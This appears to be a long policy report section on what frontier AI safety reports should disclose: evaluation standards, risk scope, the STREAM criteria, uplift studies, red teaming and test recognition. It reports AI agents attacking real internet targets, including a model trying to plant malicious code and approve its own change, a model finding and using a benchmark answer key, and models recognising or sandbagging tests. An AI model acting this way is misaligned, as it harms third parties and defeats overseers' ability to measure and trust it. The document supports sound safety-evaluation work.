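The document leaves out much of what a frontier safety report needs. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search. NIST has begun to fill that last gap: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment on 24 November, with responses due by 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that NIST's AI centre now uses.)

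Canada's contribution applies to developers as well as outsiders. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department, proposes that every evaluator disclose at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- what it measured and how
- the model or system and its settings
- the limitations and statistical uncertainty
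- any conflicts of interest

ISED wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right isn't clearly better. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have helped with Larch, because a confidence interval allows for luck in the choice of questions and can't correct a bad scoring rule. Larch's 48% would have an interval of roughly 41% to 55%, well below the 60% trigger, which would make the result look more reliable.

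ISED also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the model. These look much like the Forum's tiers, but ISED starts from maximum transparency and asks evaluators to choose deliberately what to withhold, while the Forum shares information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. In doubtful cases, which must be common in biology, ISED's approach would favour publishing information that the Forum's would withhold.

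Like the Forum, ISED asks evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets and attack methods. It also asks them to withhold a large share of any test set, since later models may train on published questions. Instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, an evaluator would explain how it built and validated the questions and perhaps supply harmless examples.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST's AI centre and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent breaks its operator's controls during training or testing without being told to. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. Its definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm, so it includes near misses, some of which California's final law left out.

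### Who should write the standard?

Industry groups might write standards their members already meet and leave out whatever is embarrassing or expensive. Governments that lack expertise might then adopt those standards. The Forum's brief gives some grounds for this concern. Under the brief, training data would stay private, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because the data is proprietary, and a reader can't tell which reason matters in a given case. The brief also includes only what had enough support to be published, which gives reluctant participants something close to a veto.

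The usual reply is that developers know things nobody else does, because they run most of the tests, see how people attack their models, and can judge which details would help an attacker. Government bodies seem to accept this. NIST based its benchmark guidance partly on its work with leading US developers, and industry representatives joined the international network's talks on evaluation practice in December 2025, according to NIST (2026).

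The texts that companies wrote are not the weakest in the table, so it doesn't support the idea that industry authorship makes standards weak. All of these texts are voluntary, though the European standards will have the legal effect described above.

| Text | Who drafted it | Catastrophic risk | What a developer could omit and still conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards committee | Not specifically | Any public report |
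| European standards (in preparation) | European standards committee | Not a focus | Any report on a frontier model as such |
| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | NIST, with public comment | Yes, in the profile | Any public report |
| NIST's benchmark guidance (draft) | NIST, drawing on work with developers | Not specifically | Any other kind of test |
| NIST's documentation standard (draft) | NIST, with public comment | Only if the developer includes it | Everything but the model's identity, under the basic template |
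| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 governments and the OECD | Yes | The results for any particular model |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Companies, academics and civil society | Yes | Any item |
| Frontier Model Forum tiers | Member companies, with outside experts | Biological only | Security, internal use, the release decision, hazardous findings |
| International network and ISED guidance | Government institutes | Depends on the test | Any judgement of the overall risk |

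The Forum's brief asks developers to publish more about a biological test than NIST's basic template requires on any topic. It includes items a purely self-serving group would have avoided, such as the limitations of each study and the level of risk before and after safeguards. Its weaknesses are its narrow scope and the discretion it gives developers.

Standards written by a government agency aren't necessarily independent of industry either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the agency's duties, which include being industry's main point of contact in the US government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An agency with those duties may be reluctant to demand much from American companies.

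Still, developers' expertise is a better reason to consult them than to let them decide. They can explain well why a particular detail is dangerous. But deciding whether to publish doubtful cases means deciding how much risk the public should bear for the sake of openness, and developers have a stake in that decision. ISED recognised much the same hazards but chose the opposite default.

Any interested party may write a NIST profile, so a group of evaluators or a regulator could draft one for frontier models that makes the evaluation heading compulsory and adds threat models and safeguards. The drafters wouldn't need developers' consent, but developers could ignore the profile unless a law required them to follow it.

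## Which risks must a report cover?

Anthropic and the California legislators who passed SB 53 focus on catastrophic risks: biological and chemical weapons, AI systems that escape human control and, depending on the document, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Many researchers who study discrimination, labour and online abuse think a safety report must also cover the harm AI does now, such as bias, privacy breaches, child abuse, damage to users' mental health, mistreatment of workers and environmental damage from data centres.

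Anthropic's February *Risk Report* names child safety, self-harm, political bias and effects on jobs as subjects its teams study, but leaves them to other work.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

Anthropic explains in an appendix to that report that it expects giving a few risks extra attention to produce better safeguards and analysis than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It prioritizes a threat if the potential damage is both large and likely, AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies, and the scenario looks plausible when compared with historical cases. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether people would have enough warning to react.

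The first criterion relies on expected damage, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. A model whose bad medical advice kills 200 people every year has a tenth of that toll, so the pandemic risk deserves more attention even though the pandemic will probably never happen.

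However, nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 probability. If the true figure is a hundred times smaller, the expected toll falls to 20 deaths and the bad medical advice is the bigger problem. Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes estimates expected damage only roughly and at other times reasons informally.

Irreversibility is a better argument for covering catastrophic risks, because it doesn't depend on a precise probability. If a model gives biased loan advice, complaints and journalists can expose the problem, and the developer can then correct the model and compensate the people it harmed. But nobody can recall a pathogen after it has been released, and with some catastrophic risks the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. A report written beforehand is therefore one of the few chances to catch the problem.

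Readers can also absorb only so much. Anthropic's August risk report covers a handful of threats in 186 pages. Adding half a dozen subjects could double its length, and regulators already handle some of them, such as discrimination and data protection.

### The case for covering present harms

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and filling the world with synthetic media. They wanted regulation to make developers document their training data and models, and they wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four writers, had led the original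 model card proposal.

Developers can't easily answer their demand for a say. Anthropic wrote the criteria for its own risk reports and decides which threats meet them. A contractor who labels violent images, or a parent whose child talks to a chatbot every night, might rank the threats differently. Weighing ordinary injuries against a small chance of disaster is a value judgement, and developers have no special authority to make it for everyone else.

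In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, mainly from Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating a system at three levels: what it can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and institutions. They found that most existing evaluations covered only the first level. For example, a test might show that a model gives accurate medical information without showing whether frightened patients understand it or stop seeing their doctor.

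Present harms also leave evidence that a developer can count, though some are easier to count than others. A developer can measure how often its model gives dangerous advice to someone who mentions suicide, but it would struggle to work out how many people lost their jobs because of one model rather than its competitors. Environmental impact is fairly easy to report. The 100 indicators that Bommasani and colleagues proposed include energy use and carbon emissions, which a report can cover with a couple of figures.

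### A detailed report on a present harm

OpenAI's card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images (OpenAI, 2026) shows how specific such reporting can be. The classifier is meant to catch even images that investigators have never seen before. The card covers the training data, definitions, tests on stored images and live uploads, trials by partner companies, performance by demographic group, and known limitations.

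Some of the results are encouraging. OpenAI estimated that, on users' uploads, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, which would spare reviewers much distressing, needless work. At one partner, fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

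Most importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main detection signal caught only about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Out of 1,000 abusive images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 in the Black group and between 97 and 155 in each of the others. If the test images resemble real ones, a platform that relied on the classifier would protect Black children considerably less well than other children.

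With this breakdown, a platform can lower its detection threshold or send more images to human reviewers, and OpenAI has a specific fault to investigate. Rodriguez and colleagues note that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition, though they don't know whether it will here. They also can't say whether competing classifiers do better, because the other vendors publish no cards. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the missing cards to a market dominated by a few suppliers. Makers of general-purpose models compete for developers who want to know how well the models perform, but makers of child-safety tools haven't faced that pressure.

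The card is good evidence that a company can report on a present harm as rigorously as on a biological threat, and perhaps more so. But a classifier has one task, and trained reviewers can usually decide whether its answer was right. A chatbot's effect on mental health is harder to test because there is no archive of correctly labelled cases showing whether months of conversation made someone worse. A frontier developer could copy the card's methods to measure, for example, how often users can get a model to produce abusive images, but would have to invent new methods for some other harms.

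### The missing chapter on cyberattack

Even if developers agreed to cover only catastrophic risks, they could still disagree about which ones. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists the three threat models in Anthropic's August risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattack isn't among them, but OpenAI's safety framework has had a cybersecurity category since 2023.

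A blog post about the cyber content of the August edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), criticizes the report for giving cyber no chapter, rating or threshold, even though it drives more change than any other subject in the document. The post finds cyber evidence in the sections on monitoring, data retention, security incidents and preventing rivals from using a model's answers to copy it.

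In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

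Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" in an explanation quoted by The Next Web. It added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5 from general release until it had stronger safeguards ready, because tests before release showed a large advance in offensive hacking.

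Anthropic explains the omission with the general reasoning in the February appendix, which lists cyberattacks among the risks that other teams handle, in this case the team that tracks how criminals use its models. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Cyberattacks have been expensive and sometimes dangerous, but they have not caused harm on that scale. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have historically done less damage, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that.

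The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with it. Anthropic has itself given reasons to expect the historical pattern to change. On 27 August, thirteen days after the risk report came out, it joined OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Pacifici, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, quoting Axios). The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a wave of attacks on hospitals could kill many people without destabilising global systems, but a definition of catastrophe that excludes such a wave is very demanding.

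Anthropic does publish a good deal about cyberattacks elsewhere. Its system cards report tests of the models' hacking ability. In June 2026 it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack.

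A reader who collects all of this still lacks an overall judgement of the remaining risk, which a risk report gives for its chosen threats. The gap is widest for deliberate misuse. The August edition's section on misalignment covers a model that attacks a hospital on its own initiative, but none of the three threat models covers a criminal who uses the model to attack the same hospital. Anthropic could reasonably have left cyberattacks out in February, but the case for omitting them was much weaker by August, when cyber evidence had changed one of its ratings and delayed a release.

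Critics also dispute what the chosen threat models should include. Mowshowitz objects that the misalignment chapter covers intentional harm but excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In his view, most of the damage was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

Anthropic also found that it had defined biological risk too narrowly. Its February report covered the threat, but Anthropic later disclosed that its classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations and admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

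### A fixed list and a duty to look further

The EU's Code of Practice is an attempt to combine the two positions. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others, considering possible effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material.

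This settles the argument about cyberattack, at least for reports to the regulator. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office an assessment of cyber offence whatever its public risk report contains. In February it said it would use separate documents to meet any legal requirements beyond that report's scope.

The duty to look further is limited, because a signatory must fully assess an additional risk only if it is "systemic". Among other things, this means that the risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a large impact. Many present harms would fail that test. Older and weaker models can also discriminate between job applicants or give bad advice to someone in distress, so a developer could decide that these harms aren't systemic and skip the full assessment. Low pay for data workers fits the definition even less, because it comes from how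 a company makes the model rather than from what the model can do.

A fixed list can also narrow the search for risks. Mowshowitz worries that people will treat the selected threat models as covering every threat that matters. Anthropic's misalignment chapter covers eight pathways to disaster, and he argues that addressing eight dangers identified in advance is poor evidence about a ninth. An official could check whether a developer has met the duty by asking which additional risks it considered and rejected, and why. An empty list would suggest that the developer had not searched thoroughly.

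The Code therefore sets a useful minimum for catastrophic risk and allows for present harms to be considered. It leaves the original disagreement mostly unresolved, because the developer still decides, at least initially, which harms are serious enough to report.

### One model under both views

Suppose Larch's model, the one with the flawed biology test, is a chat assistant with 20 million weekly users, some of them teenagers. It can write software and generate images, and employers use it to sort job applications. The table lists what Larch's report would need to cover under each view.

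| Content of the report | Catastrophic focus | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required |
| Help with cyberattacks | Disputed: Anthropic's risk report has no threat model for it | Required |
| Whether the model evades monitoring or pursues goals of its own | Required | Required |
| Ability to automate AI research | Required | Required |
| Strength of safeguards, and security against theft | Required | Required |
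| How often users can make it produce sexual images of children | Left out | Required |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm, for adults and teenagers, in short and long conversations | Left out | Required |
| Job applicants it recommends, by sex, race and age | Left out | Required |
| Personal information it reveals from its training data | Left out | Required |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Left out | Required |
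| Energy, water and carbon emissions | Left out | Required |

The narrower report, which covers only catastrophic risks, leaves out six of the eleven items. If one in 1,000 of Larch's 20 million users talks to the model about suicide in a given week, that is 20,000 people. If the model replies unsafely to 1% of them, it gives 200 unsafe replies every week. Larch could omit these from its report and still fully meet the catastrophic standard.

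But the broad report would still have included the flawed biology test, and a reader with six more chapters to get through would be less likely to notice the mistake. If Larch had money for only one more month of testing, the best use of it would probably be to repeat the biology test with refusals switched off.

Larch probably won't face such a stark choice, because few people who know how to test replies about suicide also know how to test for help with pathogens. The six omitted items can also be split between two documents. The first four depend on how the model behaves, and Larch could test them before release, so they belong in the model's system card. Wages and emissions depend mostly on how Larch runs its business and would fit better in an annual company report. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, already covers subjects such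 as prosperity and democracy separately.

The drawback of covering present harms in a separate document is that it may have no deadlines, required contents or named approvers, and a company can quietly drop it in a bad year. Anthropic's risk report has all three because they are set by its safety policy, which the company calls a framework "for addressing catastrophic risks". Some rating indexes include present harms in developers' scores, which gives companies a reason to keep publishing. Larch could also list the harms it left out of its safety report, with the reason for each and the document that covers it. For the 200 unsafe replies a week, it would have to name a document or admit that none exists.

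## What must be reported about each dangerous capability test?

Whichever risks a developer covers, much of its evidence will come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. The scores mean little without details of the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, lists the details a report should give about chemical and biological tests. Most of the group work at METR, GovAI, Stanford or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. They revised the standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

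STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with predefined scoring rules. Only information in the report counts, so a developer that uses someone else's benchmark has to repeat the human scores from the original paper. The standard covers only reporting, so a bad test can earn full marks if the report gives readers enough information to see that it is bad.

### The six categories

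Threat relevance is the link between a test and a real danger. The developer names the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon, and the ability the test measures. It also states which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability, and includes a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. Many tests are informative in only one direction. A model that fails an easy biology quiz probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but a model that passes may just have a good memory. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether Larch's 48% is reassuring or irrelevant.

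For test construction and grading, a report must include the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, how they checked it, and who marked the answers. A rigid key may lower a score by rejecting correct answers that use different units, while an AI grader may raise it by favouring models from its own family. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the score is due to the marking rather than the model.

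Elicitation details help a reader distinguish a weak model from a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. The developer should identify the version it tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. If refusals affected the result, it should disclose by how much, for instance by reporting how many questions the model refused. Larch could have marked refusals as wrong answers and still earned full credit, but it would normally have had to disclose all 80 refusals, which would have alerted a careful reader.

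*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) usefully adds that reports should state whether the score was still rising at the largest computing budget the developer tried. If it was, the published figure is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers seem to accept the general principle of disclosing test conditions, at least for outside evaluators. According to the same paper, OpenAI's 2026 playbook for third-party assessments requires evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools, their elicitation methods and their validity checks.

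For model performance, a report gives the average or best score (or both), the statistical uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions. Without them, a reader can't tell a typical result from a lucky or unlucky one, or see how much the score depends on the set-up. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model averages 47% under standard conditions. With extra software support, higher limits and the best of five answers to each question, it scores 64%. Elsewhere in the same paper, an imaginary developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, so a similar change of conditions could reverse the conclusion. (Choosing the best of five answers probably overstates the danger a little, because an attacker without the answer key can't be sure which one is best.)

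Baselines show what a score means in practice. The most informative comparison is usually with human experts, and the report should state how many took part, their qualifications and scores, how the developer recruited them, and how much time, help and incentive they had. Experts with no reason to try hard will set a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human comparison must explain why and provide another baseline, such as thresholds set by a panel of specialists. Comparing a model only with other models is risky, because each model can seem only slightly more capable than the last even as their capabilities become dangerous.

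Interpretation connects the scores to a decision. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, which results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered those criteria in advance. It also predicts how performance might improve over the next few months, states how long staff had to consider the results before release, and describes any notable disagreements. Without this category, readers can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision to release the model.

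### Counting, grading and withholding

STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. Three apply to tests graded by humans and three to tests graded by AI, and neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Another three apply if the developer has a human baseline, and two different ones apply if it doesn't.

| Category | All criteria | Open-ended test with a human baseline | Multiple-choice test without one |
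|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model performance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Baselines | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 23 | 19 |

A grader awards 1 point if a report satisfies a criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Half a point requires everything on a list of minimum contents, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list. For example, a sample question with an answer earns half a point, and a note on whether the question is typical of the test earns the other half. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, and offer half points mainly to recognise good-faith efforts.

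The work is probably manageable. Many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet, a three-page template is available, and a developer can answer the five interpretation criteria once for all its tests.

Some details would help an attacker, such as the prompts that got past a model's refusals. A developer can omit these without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation, a statement of what it checked. For elicitation, the institute might confirm that the developer used good methods. Readers would then learn more than under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which don't require a public note of the omission.

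An attestation stating only that an institute received some files would be of little use to readers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators say whether redactions affect their conclusions, as METR did in its pilot assessment, and an attestation could include the same statement. Some testers already publish their own reports, separate from the developer's. SecureBio, for instance, has done so for models it assessed before release, including GPT-5.5.

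### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting independently, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report because they were short of time. The group then discussed each judgement and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered the comments before finalising their grades.

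For each criterion, they took the best mark that any test in any of the reports had earned. By this measure, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven, even partly.

These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make each one look better than it was. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, but its account of a set of long-form biology questions met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account of any test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

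The seven unmet criteria include some of the most informative: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's report describes a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something complicated. Publishing one heavily redacted question would have helped, with little risk of later models training on the test.

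Other omissions would have been even easier to fix. All three reports include a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for six tests, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

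The findings cover reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that were already fairly open. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they hoped others would repeat the exercise on newer models and extend it to other kinds of risk. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat, an extension or a second version of the standard, so it is unclear whether developers have closed the gaps.

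The nearest thing to a more recent check covers benchmarks of every kind. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of model and benchmark combinations were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Missing settings could matter a good deal, because where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Most of the results come from ordinary capability tests, so they are only weak evidence about how developers report weapons-related tests.

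### How a missing line can hide an improvement

All three reports test virology with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Its new model, o3, scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires the model to identify every correct answer.

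| Format | o1 | o3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Identify all the correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 percentage points |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier test may be saturated, meaning a better model can't score much higher on it. A harder format can also magnify small differences. If each question has five statements and a model must judge all five correctly to get the mark, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly, with independent errors, will get the mark on about 35% of questions (0.81⁵). A model that judges 85% correctly will get it on about 44%, so a difference of four points per statement becomes nine points on the test.

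A government official who saw that both models scored 59% might reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, and that any safeguards adequate for o1 would also be enough for o3. OpenAI stated the format but did not warn that it might be too easy to show a difference between the two models. STREAM requires developers to flag and justify changes to a benchmark's recommended method, and OpenAI's report did this well for the test on laboratory protocols.

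The omission is partly excusable because SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the change of format may not account for the whole difference.

### Uplift studies, red teaming and safeguards

The first version of STREAM doesn't fully cover tests that involve people, such as human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model's help. These studies resemble what an attacker would do more closely than a quiz does, but they can go wrong in more ways.

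Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that people in the comparison group might consult a chatbot after hours. People in the AI group might not realise they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. In a shared laboratory, one participant's mistake can contaminate equipment and ruin someone else's samples. In an appendix, STREAM provisionally recommends reporting how the organisers chose the task and recruited participants, how much AI experience and training the participants had, which models and safeguards the study used, and what the organisers did to prevent cheating and contamination.

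Researchers disagree about how to handle the statistics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict threshold for new claims of cause and effect, under which chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 0.5% of the time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies and favours describing in detail how the AI changed what people did, arguing that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no.

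Many studies are too small to meet the strict threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants and a pilot with five people in each group. The pilot would have missed the threshold even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed. If the AI made no difference and the same five people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put all five in the same group in 2 of the 252 possible divisions, a probability of 0.8%.

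Describing the results is therefore the realistic choice for studies of this size, and developers should word their conclusions accordingly. The same paper summarises the eight-person trial as finding "no evidence of uplift", which is weak reassurance because a trial that small could easily miss a substantial effect.

Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, often has no fixed set of questions, so STREAM's criteria on scoring fit it poorly. An earlier proposal is more suitable. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 works on evaluation and interviewed ten experts to decide what readers need to know about the circumstances of any test. Their card has six headings:

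- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the developer selected and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

Under every heading, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

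Suppose Larch reports that outside experts failed to get past its safeguards. This is good evidence if the experts had six weeks and could see how the filters worked, but weak evidence if they had only two days and the public chat window. Larch's report could be accurate without stating how much time or access the experts had.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only three reports gave any details of how the organisation chose its auditors, or of their conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people who took part in human baselines. None stated what would make the results obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model. Practice also varied within companies. Average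 scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

Like STREAM's grades, these scores measure disclosure, so a report that states and justifies its lack of outside review earns full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a three-point scale loses detail, that filling in a card takes busy auditors' time, and that readers may struggle to verify the answers. Their proposal is still the best available starting point for reporting a red-team exercise, because the strength of the result depends so much on the testers' skill and access.

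STREAM requires developers to list the safeguards that were active during a test, but not to show how well they work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations on how to show this. Developers would test safeguards against shared benchmarks and report the results for each type of biological risk. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, which is essential because a filter could stop every dangerous question about biology by blocking all questions about biology. Finally, they would report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once the safeguards are bypassed.

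GovAI wants a separate judgement for each major way a company offers a model, because the model's protections may differ between platforms. A thorough check of this kind might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers sooner if it had included the company's contractor platforms. GovAI accepts that its recommendations don't cover everything. Current tests concentrate on model-level protections and largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

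### Tests that a model may recognise

STREAM's criteria do not address the possibility that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from developers' publications. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it.

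A model may recognise a test without saying so. The system card for Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned a possible test in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, Anthropic also found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. Because the figures come from different tests, they don't show exactly how much recognition goes unspoken, but they suggest that counting a model's remarks is not enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that system cards typically rely on such counts, using another AI model to search the written reasoning for these remarks.

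It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. The same paper describes an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about a test changed the answers of openly available models little or not at all. But when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, the model took covert actions more often. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so a developer can't assume it is negligible.

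Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes against its operators in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, well over the limit. Averaging the two settings together would hide this difference. With equal numbers of cases from each setting, a model that never misbehaves in tests but always does in ordinary use has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

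They propose restricting each claim to what the evidence supports. A statement that the model *can* do something still holds, because testers saw the model do it. A statement about how often it does so should apply only to the test conditions, unless the developer has measured how the rate differs in ordinary use. A claim that the rate is below a safety limit should not extend to ordinary use if there is good evidence that models suppress the behaviour in tests.

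Low scores on dangerous capability tests are therefore more doubtful than high ones. A model can't fake a high score without cheating, as Opus 4.6 did, but it could get questions wrong on purpose. Even if Larch repeated its biology test with refusals switched off and the model scored 48% again, the model might still have missed questions deliberately.

Measuring the differential requires matching tasks that look like ordinary use, but a biological weapons test may have no natural everyday version. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a partial solution from the UK's AI Security Institute, which compares tests with records of real deployments. This helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by artificial surroundings. Tasks that also arise in real use should make the model equally suspicious there, so the test is still a reasonable guide.

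For each test, a developer should at least report how often the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and how the developer looked for those signs. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists ways to reduce the problem of models recognising tests, including making tests more realistic and suppressing the model's awareness. A developer that tries any of these should publish the scores with and without the change. A developer that hasn't checked for recognition should present a low score as what the model did in a test it may have recognised, not as the limit of what the model can do.

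## Should a report argue that risk is acceptable, or present results?

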